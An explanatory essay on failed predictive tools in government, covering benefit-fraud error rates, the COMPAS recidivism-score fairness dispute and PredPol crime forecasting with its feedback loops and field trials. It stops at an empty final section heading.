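# What failed predictive tools in policing and welfare teach governments about deploying AI agents

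## What did these tools do, and what counts as a failure?

A predictive tool is software that guides official decisions by estimating how likely a person, case or place is to have some future or hidden outcome. Since about 2010, governments have used such tools, along with simpler automatic rules, to help decide whom to detain, where to patrol, which families to investigate and whom to accuse of benefit fraud. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) traces the ambition behind these tools to the decades after the Second World War, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began as a research arm for the US Air Force, took its methods to American city governments.

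Four kinds of systems have drawn most of the attention. Recidivism scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released, and judges consult them when deciding whom to hold in jail before trial. Police commanders use crime forecasts to choose which areas to patrol. In child protection, screening scores help hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Benefit-fraud and debt systems select claims for an agency to check, and some have sent out accusations or bills with almost no human involvement. These tools are widely used. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found more than 60% of Americans lived in places that used risk scores in pre-trial decisions.

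### Three technologies under one name

People use the words "AI" and "algorithm" for three technologies that go wrong in different ways.

A learned score comes from a statistical procedure that works out from old cases which recorded facts went together with the outcome and how much weight each should get. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for example, gives families in one Pennsylvania county a risk score from 1 to 20. Rule-based automation is software that applies fixed, human-written rules to records without learning from data. Florida, Texas and California have run benefit eligibility platforms of this type. A language-model agent is a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that uses tools such as databases, forms or e-mail to carry out a task in several steps. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction, so that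 it can query public databases while handling a citizen's question.

These examples come from *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), which also found that 31% of 91 influential papers on AI in government used one type of system to motivate the research and then studied another. Officials also struggle with this distinction. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2018, and Levy and colleagues recount that its members spent the first months failing to agree on what they were supposed to examine, including whether an Excel spreadsheet counted. Zajko (2023) observes in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* that fairly simple automation is often labelled "AI".

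The confusion matters in practice because the repair depends on the technology. When a written rule is wrong, a programmer can find the line and change it. A learned score will wrongly flag some people even when it works as designed, so the agency has to ask how many, and what happens to them. With an agent, the agency has to check a whole sequence of actions.

### How a score is built

Building a score takes past records, a proxy, a model, a threshold and an official action. For the child-welfare hotline, the agency starts with several years of old reports and whatever its files held about each family when the call came in.

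Then someone has to choose what to predict. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future. The hotline worker would ask whether this child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. No database holds the answer, so the designers use a proxy, a recorded event that the tool predicts in place of what the agency cares about. The proxy might be a second call about the same child within six months, or the child's removal from home within two years. Neither is the same as harm, since a neighbour may call again about a child who is safe, and harm to another child may go unreported.

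The model weighs the facts in the file to match the proxy as closely as possible in the old cases, and outputs a number. A threshold turns the number into a category like "high risk", and the agency attaches an action to that category, such as an investigation, a stay in jail or a letter demanding money. Where to set the threshold is a policy choice. A lower one catches more of the cases the agency wants but also wrongly flags more people. Even when an official makes the final decision, they may accept the model's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias.

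The records are incomplete because an agency learns outcomes only for the cases it acted on, a problem known as selective labels. Courts see new arrests only among defendants whom judges released, and a child-welfare agency sees removals from home only among families it investigated. Coston and colleagues add that investigation sometimes leads to services that help, and families who did well for that reason look, in the data, like families who were never at risk. An agency that relies on a model fitted carelessly to those records will screen out families its services would help.

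A tool can also create a feedback loop, in which its output changes the data that it or its successor later learns from. If police send more officers to a district because of a forecast, those officers will probably record more offences there, and the next forecast will use those records.

### What the error rates mean

Suppose a benefit agency has 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. The agency buys a tool that correctly flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones.

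| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags (980 of 9,800, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag (40 of 200, or 20%). Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (160 of 1,140, or about 14%). So if the agency treats every flag as an accusation, it wrongly accuses about six of every seven people it flags.

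A vendor could truthfully report that the tool sorts 89.8% of claims correctly. Software that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

The trouble is the base rate. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small slice of the honest group swamps a large slice of the dishonest one. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper on recidivism scores, gives the general relation, where p is the base rate:

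false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

To be right about half the people it flags while still catching 80% of the fraud, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 1.6%. If one claim in five were fraudulent instead, the original tool would be right about 67% of the people it flagged.

A base rate of 2% is plausible. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), estimates that overpayments due to fraud make up 2.2% of benefit spending, based on a sample of claims that a specialist team checks. The match with the example is loose, because this figure is a share of money, not claims, and includes cases where staff only suspect intent. The rate also ranges from 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to roughly zero for the State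 Pension, so a tool with the same error rates everywhere could be tolerable on one benefit and useless on another. Checking a sample also helps an agency estimate its false negative rate, which it cannot do by looking only at flagged claims, because it never sees the 40 frauds it missed.

A score is calibrated if people given the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Suppose 700 of the 1,140 flagged claimants rent their homes and 440 own them. If the flag is calibrated, about 98 of the renters and 62 of the owners are fraudulent, which is 14% of each group. This is useful because a flag then means the same thing for both groups, but it does not help the 980 honest claimants who were flagged.

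Whether 14% is bad depends on what a flag sets off. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) cites earlier evaluations of health-system tools, including tools for suicide risk, which suggest that a tool can do more good than harm with a precision in the single or low double digits, under reasonable assumptions about the burden and benefit of the response. An unneeded offer of help does little harm. If the benefit agency follows up a flag by asking for a missing payslip, 980 honest people lose some time, but if it stops their payments before asking, some of them will miss the rent.

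### Five kinds of failure

Precision alone doesn't determine whether a tool is a success or a failure. Five things can go wrong, and they are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

The plainest failure is that the tool does not predict. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complain that scholars and policymakers tend to assume a deployed system works and then argue about whether it is fair. Often the system doesn't work, as an example from medicine shows. Hospitals widely adopted a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues report that an outside test found the system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. A shadow run, in which a system processes real cases but its output affects no one, can expose this failure before anyone is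 hurt.

A tool may also accurately predict the wrong thing. A model that forecasts rearrest accurately may be a poor guide to who commits crimes, because the police do not arrest everyone who offends and arrest some groups more readily than others. Overpayment is a similarly poor measure of fraud in the British benefit system. DWP puts total overpayments at 3.2% of spending, of which 0.6 percentage points come from claimants' mistakes without suspected fraud and 0.4 from officials' errors. If an agency trained a model on overpayments and called the result a fraud score, it would accuse some people of fraud because of its own errors.

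Sometimes the objection is to a tool's goal, not just its proxy. One American health system chose whom to enrol in a care programme using a tool that predicted patients' costs, and the tool underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. The usual reading is that the designers picked a bad proxy for medical need. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the less charitable possibility that the health system really did want to cut costs, in which case a better proxy would not solve the problem.

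Even a tool that accurately predicts the right thing may not improve decisions. Since 2012 Wisconsin has scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their risk of not finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores sorted pupils well, with nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduating on time, against 70% of those labelled high-risk. To see whether the label helped anyone, the study compared pupils just on either side of the threshold, who were otherwise much alike. It estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could well be zero.

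They also found that schools could have targeted help just as effectively using only information about schools and districts. A tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools, so finding the pupils at risk was not the hard part. Prediction can still help. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where the university had advising to offer the students it identified, and this data-guided advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

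The fourth failure is that the system applies a wrong or unlawful rule, which can happen without any prediction. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised benefit debts automatically, is an example. Programmers can mistranslate a policy into code or guess at what it leaves out, and in effect make law without meaning to. A rule can also be bad even when it is coded faithfully. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a system that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which would exclude women on maternity leave. Better data or a better model would not help those women, because the rule itself has to change.

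Every system makes mistakes, and the remaining failure is that nobody can find or contest them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor filling in a form to decide whether someone qualified for a state-paid carer. When the form asked about foot problems, the assessor answered that there were none because the person was an amputee, and the software had no place to record that. Mistakes can also be hard to undo once the state has acted on them. Michigan's unemployment system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and Raji and colleagues note that the state took two years to clear him.

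### How failures come to light

Most of what is known about these failures comes from cases that somebody noticed. For *Automating Public Services*, the largest survey of abandoned systems, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They found 61 systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and they acknowledge that the list may be incomplete. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any confirmed use, many of them on facial recognition. Of the 31 systems that agencies dropped after using them, 17 had attracted critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Raji and colleagues relied on a source with a similar slant, drawing 283 failures from a database of incidents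 and controversies that journalism professionals had compiled.

Neither collection includes the total number of comparable tools in use. Few governments keep a register of the systems they run, so nobody knows how many operated over the same years without a scandal. The well-known cases are therefore good evidence of how tools fail but very poor evidence of how often. They could make failure look either more or less common than it is. Tools that worked tend to stay out of the news, but so do tools that passed over people who needed help, because a family that never got a visit has no letter to show a reporter.

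## How well did recidivism scores predict, and could they be fair?

Courts use COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Northpointe, an American company now called Equivant, developed it in the 1990s. Outsiders have examined it more closely than perhaps any other score in public use.

### What COMPAS does, and what ProPublica found

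COMPAS starts from 137 questions. Defendants answer some after arrest, and the other answers come from criminal records. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the questions include whether the defendant's parents went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Race is not an input. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reports that COMPAS's developer says the recidivism score used before trial draws on only six pieces of information.

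The software produces scores from 1 to 10, labelling 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Defendants get separate scores for any new offence, for a violent offence and for failing to appear in court. Northpointe keeps the exact calculations secret, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported, and a defendant in Wisconsin challenged that secrecy in State v. Loomis.

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, tested the scores in Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched names and birth dates to later criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court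 date. They treated both medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest. The following figures come from their counts for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with enough follow-up.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
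| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

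Northpointe cited the last row of the table in response. A medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for a Black and for a white defendant, so a judge could read it the same way for both. Other researchers checked the individual scores and found them calibrated by race. Both sides' numbers were correct, and the dispute became famous because no change to the software would have satisfied everyone.

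### Why the error rates had to differ

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* shows why, using the relation between base rate, precision and error rates given earlier. The derivation considers a group of N defendants with base rate p, precision PPV, false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR.

1. The number who have a new arrest is N × p. The tool catches all of them except the share FNR, so it makes N × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
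2. If the precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. The number of wrong flags is therefore N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people with no new arrest, which is N × (1 − p). N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

With the Broward numbers, this comes to 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants.

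The first factor depends only on the share of the group that is arrested again, which the software cannot change. Suppose Northpointe had built a tool that had 61% precision and missed 37.4% of future arrests in both groups. The false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. To close that gap, the designers would have to accept different precision in the two groups or miss a larger share of future arrests in one group than in the other. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and neither was close to true in Broward County.

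Even when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. The disparity therefore did not depend on counting medium scores, which some critics said set the threshold too low. Chouldechova also cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs society between 2.6 and 15 or more times as much as a false alarm. Anyone who accepts those estimates should favor a low threshold.

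The theorem leaves a narrow exception because it applies to a yes-or-no flag, while calibration applies to each score separately. Two groups can both have calibrated scores and still differ in precision, for instance if most flagged people in one group score 9 and most in the other score 6. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, used this exception to rebuild the COMPAS scores so that they stayed calibrated and also gave equal error rates at a single cutoff for everyone. Precision then differed between the groups, and the labels produced this way are generally no longer the most accurate ones the data allow. Reich and Vijaykumar also found that more informative data make such a solution easier to reach, so deleting facts about defendants to make scores fairer can have the opposite effect.

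*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset had left too many people with new arrests in it. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But if those error rates are unchanged, the same identity implies that precision falls from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together, so nearly half of the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest.

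### Which kind of fairness matters

The theorem shows that a court cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once, but it does not establish which one the court should give up. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The argument for caring about false positive rates is that defendants wrongly scored as risky may be treated more harshly. If every defendant with a medium or high score spent 30 extra days in jail, then among all defendants who would have had no new arrest, Black defendants would serve about six more days on average than white defendants (30 days times the 21-point gap in false positive rates). Equalising the overall rates might not be enough, because the gap also appeared within smaller groups. Among defendants charged only with a misdemeanour, it persisted whether they had few or many prior offences.

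Long argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. His example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The guide doesn't know people's heights, so he turns away those with a long stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women. He might wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go, and 40 of the 80 men who are. The men's rate is higher because more men are tall, even though the guide holds everyone to the same standard. To equalise the rates, he would have to turn away women with strides as short as those of men he let in.

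For bail, equal false positive rates would mean jailing some white defendants at a score at which Black defendants are released, despite the same estimated risk. Long then imagines that a high score brings a cash payment instead of jail. Equal rates would then require Black defendants to score higher than white defendants to get the money, which critics of COMPAS did not intend.

I find this persuasive as far as it goes.

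Unequal false positive rates do not prove that a score is biased, because any calibrated score will tend to produce them when base rates differ. But false positives still lead to extra days in jail, whatever explains the unequal rates, and Long says that his argument does not make the use of COMPAS fair.

Fairness may depend partly on what a court does with the score. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the bail debate usually assumes a judge has only two options, release or jail. A court could also send text-message reminders of hearings, or pay for transport and childcare. A gap in false positive rates matters much less if a high score leads only to a reminder.

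Calibration is still worth requiring, and COMPAS scores were not well calibrated between men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of women. A judge who assumed that a high score meant the same risk for both sexes would have treated those women as more dangerous than they were. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

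Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between definitions of fairness. *Algorithmic fairness* (Demirchyan, 2025) examined AI bills proposed in Congress and several states and found that they forbid algorithmic discrimination without defining fairness. A developer and its opponents could then each judge a product by whichever definition supports their case.

### A new arrest is not the same as a new crime

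All the figures so far, on both sides of the dispute, use arrests as a proxy for reoffending. That proxy is flawed because the police arrest some groups more readily than others.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 released defendants, 400 people commit a new offence. The police arrest 300 of the offenders in the first group and 200 in the second. A score that accurately predicted arrests would put the average risk at 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. The score could also pass a calibration test, because the test would use the same arrest records. Neither ProPublica's analysis nor Northpointe's reply could have detected this problem in Broward County. Nobody can tell from the arrest records there how much of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects offending and how much reflects policing.

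One alternative is to use convictions. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) bases its forecasts on a national database of convicted offenders. A conviction is better evidence of a crime than an arrest, since a court has considered the case, but courts only convict people the police have caught. The study aims only to "partially address the historical biases" in its data. Even a perfect record of crime would not settle whether forecasts are fair, since crime rates also reflect social conditions and decisions about what to make illegal, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

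### Could ordinary people do as well?

COMPAS predicted arrests only moderately well. ProPublica compared pairs of defendants and found that the one who reoffended sooner had the higher risk label 63.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Northpointe's own study had found 68% and cited a rule of thumb that 70% or more is satisfactory. The labels were still informative, since defendants rated high risk reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of those rated low risk.

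Independent evidence on other scores was thin. ProPublica cites a 2013 review in which Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 American risk tools and found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the tools' developers.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 members of the public recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. GCN (2018), a news site on government technology, reported that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions reached 67%.

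More complicated formulas did no better. Farid's explanation, in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), was that "there's no signal" left to find. A team led by Cynthia Rudin of Duke University had already matched COMPAS with a few rules about age, sex and prior convictions. This is a strong argument against a court buying a secret formula, because the court could get the same accuracy from rules that a defendant's lawyer can read and check.

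A judge's intuition may still be less accurate than a formula. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions gave only the most useful facts, about half of the defendants were arrested again, and participants learned after every guess whether they were right. Judges work from much messier files and often never find out what happened to the defendant.

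They repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four datasets, two from COMPAS and two from another widely used tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). Only some participants got feedback after each guess. Under the original conditions, they replicated the original result, with people 64% accurate and COMPAS 65%. In the other three datasets, where new arrests or prison terms were less common, the algorithms predicted more accurately than people.

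The gap was widest for violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were arrested again. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. People without feedback did worse because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

As in the earlier fraud example, a rule that predicts no violent arrest for anybody would also score about 89%. ProPublica had found that only 20% of COMPAS's predictions of violent recidivism came true. So this comparison is good evidence that people overestimate rare risks, but it provides little evidence about whether COMPAS can identify the few people who will be arrested for a violent crime.

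A better test is how well a tool ranks people by risk. In the LSI-R dataset where 9% of people returned to prison, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten extra facts about each defendant, such as employment and drinking. The half of defendants whom participants ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. The figure was 74% for LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own simple statistical model. In the dataset with a 29% base rate, LSI-R and the model had a smaller advantage over people, at 57% for people, 62% for LSI-R and 66% for the model. Participants hardly benefited from the extra information, although the model did.

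These participants were paid volunteers from the internet, not judges, so the experiment cannot settle how a court would do.

### What nobody sees about people in jail

Comparing a score with real judges runs into selective labels, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical files. Judges release 600 of them, and 120 of those, or 20%, are arrested again. The other 400 stay in jail. The true rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 400 would have been arrested again after release, to 52%, if all of them would have. The records are consistent with any rate in that range.

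An analyst has to fill the gap with an assumption. The simplest is that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same file, which gives 20%. That will be too low if the judges noticed something not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. It may be too high if people stayed in jail mainly because they could not afford bail. The analyst could instead trust past judges and assume that wherever they released nobody, everyone would have offended. Mitchell and colleagues consider such assumptions convenient but unlikely to hold.

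*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City, is probably the best case for scores. It made the comparison in a cleverer way, using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random while some judges are much more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, the two groups of 100 should be similar. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and remove the ten that an algorithm ranks as riskiest, as if it had jailed them. The remaining 80 were all released, so the researchers can check records of how they behaved instead of guessing. If fewer of these 80 got into trouble than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices than the strict judge about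 whom to jail.

The simulations suggested potentially large gains from following the algorithm. A court could have jailed the same number of people with fewer failures after release, or jailed fewer people with no more failures.

The comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges see the same kinds of defendants, and that lenient judges are no better at spotting danger signs that the files leave out. It also covers only the decision to jail more people. Jailing fewer means releasing some defendants whom every judge might have jailed, so the researchers must estimate those defendants' behaviour from that of released defendants with similar files. A judge may also be weighing things that the algorithm was not designed to predict, such as whether a defendant has children to look after, so an apparently bad prediction may be a decision with a different aim.

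Later work supports the view that judges could make better predictions. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct before trial, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. But the New York simulation let the algorithm decide alone, whereas real courts usually give the score to a judge, who is free to ignore it.

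## Did crime forecasts find crime or follow the police?

Police records have gaps too, because officers miss much of the crime in places they don't patrol. A forecast based on those records could create a feedback loop that keeps sending officers to the same streets, whether or not crime is worse there.

*Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a 2016 survey in which more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces were using predictive tools or actively exploring them.

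### How PredPol forecast crime

The best-known product came from PredPol, an American company that changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Its software divided a city into boxes about 150 metres on each side and picked out those where crime seemed most likely during the next shift. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the method, which resembles one that seismologists use for aftershocks. A burglary seems to make another nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes further tremors more likely.

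In words, the forecast for a box is its usual crime rate plus a temporary increase after each recent crime there. In symbols:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box n at time t, and μₙ is the usual rate, which the software estimates from the past year. The sum covers every earlier crime in the box, and tᵢ is the time of each. On average, each crime leads to θ more, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would at first add 0.02 crimes per day to the forecast, and about half as much a week later.

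The formula uses no data on race or income, and PredPol's founders called the system "race-neutral". It also uses no data on unrecorded crimes, so it can only forecast crimes that police will hear about or discover.

### How patrols can feed a forecast

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B, and represents the crime database as an urn.

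1. The urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, marked with its district.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the district marked on it and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball for that district. This happens on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B.

Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match each district's share of crime. B would then get 11 patrols in every 21, or 52.4%.

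If B's share of the balls is y, then on an average day the officer adds 0.11 × y balls for B and 0.10 × (1 − y) for A. The ratio of new B balls to new A balls is therefore 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn. When the districts have equal numbers of balls, B gets 52.4% of the new ones, which matches its share of the crime. But when B has 90% of the balls, it gets 90.8% of the new ones, and at 99% it gets 99.1%. B's share keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the system eventually sends every patrol to B, leaving no police to record crime in A, which has almost as much.

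The shift toward B can take a very long time. If the urn starts evenly split and keeps every ball, it has to grow more than a billionfold before B gets 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, old records and early luck would matter more than the one-point difference in crime. Even with identical crime rates, patrols could settle into an uneven split, because the officer never collects enough evidence from the neglected district to correct it.

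The drift is much faster if crime rates differ more or if the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with data from two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them.

Residents' reports weaken the loop, since people can call the police from a district that nobody is patrolling. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight in the records, and crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of patrols settles at 53.6%, only slightly above the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when the districts differ more, which is also when a forecast is most useful to the police. With rates of 10% and 30%, B should get 75% of patrols but would get 82%.

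Ensign and colleagues also found a way to fix this by discarding some of the crimes officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to B, the system ignores 90% of what officers discover there and only 10% of what they discover in A. Sending more patrols to an area then no longer adds more crimes to its record. The system treats residents' reports separately because they don't depend on where officers patrol.

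The table shows B's share of newly recorded crime in the example with rates of 10% and 11%.

| Share of patrols going to B | Discoveries only | Discoveries and residents' reports | Discoveries after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 65.5% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 68.4% | 52.4% |

In a simulation, the same correction worked on PredPol's own algorithm, although the forecasts remained noisy. Police can make the correction without access to the vendor's code, because they only have to filter the data they put in.

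But the correction assumes that residents report crime equally well, and that patrol officers are equally good at finding it, everywhere. Neither is likely. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts. Reporting also depends on trust in the police. After officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected.

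### A simulation with drug crime in Oakland

To find out how far police records are from the truth, researchers need another measure of crime. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population of Oakland to estimate where users of illegal drugs lived. Drug users appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

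Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records to see which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The researchers also tested for a feedback loop by adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police. The forecasts for those places rose further and further above those for everywhere else.

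One objection is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Officers find most drug offences by looking for them, whereas burglary victims usually call the police. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a reply from the research group where Lum worked, answers that drugs were simply the crime with a better measure available, and that residents also report crime unevenly. The general warning is right, but the reply doesn't establish how large the bias would be for burglary or which groups it would hurt. Isaac cites survey research in which non-white victims were less likely to report crimes, but a 2012 federal report found that Black and Latino victims were more likely to.

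*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also suggests that the loop is common but not inevitable. It used real crime data from Baltimore to simulate three forecasting systems. Racial bias grew in most scenarios, but not when changes in crime moved police attention to different neighbourhoods.

### Did forecasts reduce crime?

The most favourable field evidence comes from a trial that Mohler and colleagues ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Every day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst each chose boxes on a map to patrol, usually 20 for each 12-hour shift. Officers then received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

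The algorithm predicted reported crime better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, its boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes on days when officers did not see its map. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on days when officers did not see the analyst's map, and boxes placed at random would have contained about 1%. In Maidstone, an English district where officers saw neither map, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% and the analyst's contained 6.8%.

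In the main result, patrols in the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, while patrols in the analysts' boxes had no statistically significant effect. PredPol had a stake in this finding. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company, and three more sat on its advisory board.

The 7.4% comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the algorithm's boxes with days when they spent less, not from comparing algorithm days with analyst days. The choice of map was random, but the time officers spent using it was not. Officers visited the boxes when they were free, so they would have less time there on days when more crimes led to more calls for help. That would make the patrols look effective even if they prevented nothing.

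The direct comparison is much less impressive. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In Southwest, they recorded 981 on 117 algorithm days and 986 on 117 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes per day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. If patrols on one day also deter crime on the next, these numbers would understate a real difference, but they give little reason to think switching from analysts to the algorithm cut crime noticeably. Three researchers, including PredPol's two co-founders, acknowledged in a later paper that the trial was not precise enough to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

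An independent trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that forecasts reduced crime either. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) compares crime in six police districts. Three used a statistical model to mark blocks where a property crime was likely in the next month. The other three kept sending officers to recent clusters of crime. Both groups could pay overtime for patrols in the places they chose.

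With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The police also did not carry out the plan consistently. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to agree on tactics, and the hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60%. In the first four months, when the effort was greatest, property crime in two of the forecast districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. Officers there stopped people for minor violations and asked residents about recent crimes, and a dedicated sergeant supervised them. The third forecast district used different tactics and saw no significant change. Since all three had forecasts, the tactics or the extra hours may explain the temporary success better than the map does.

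### Did the forecasts change who was arrested?

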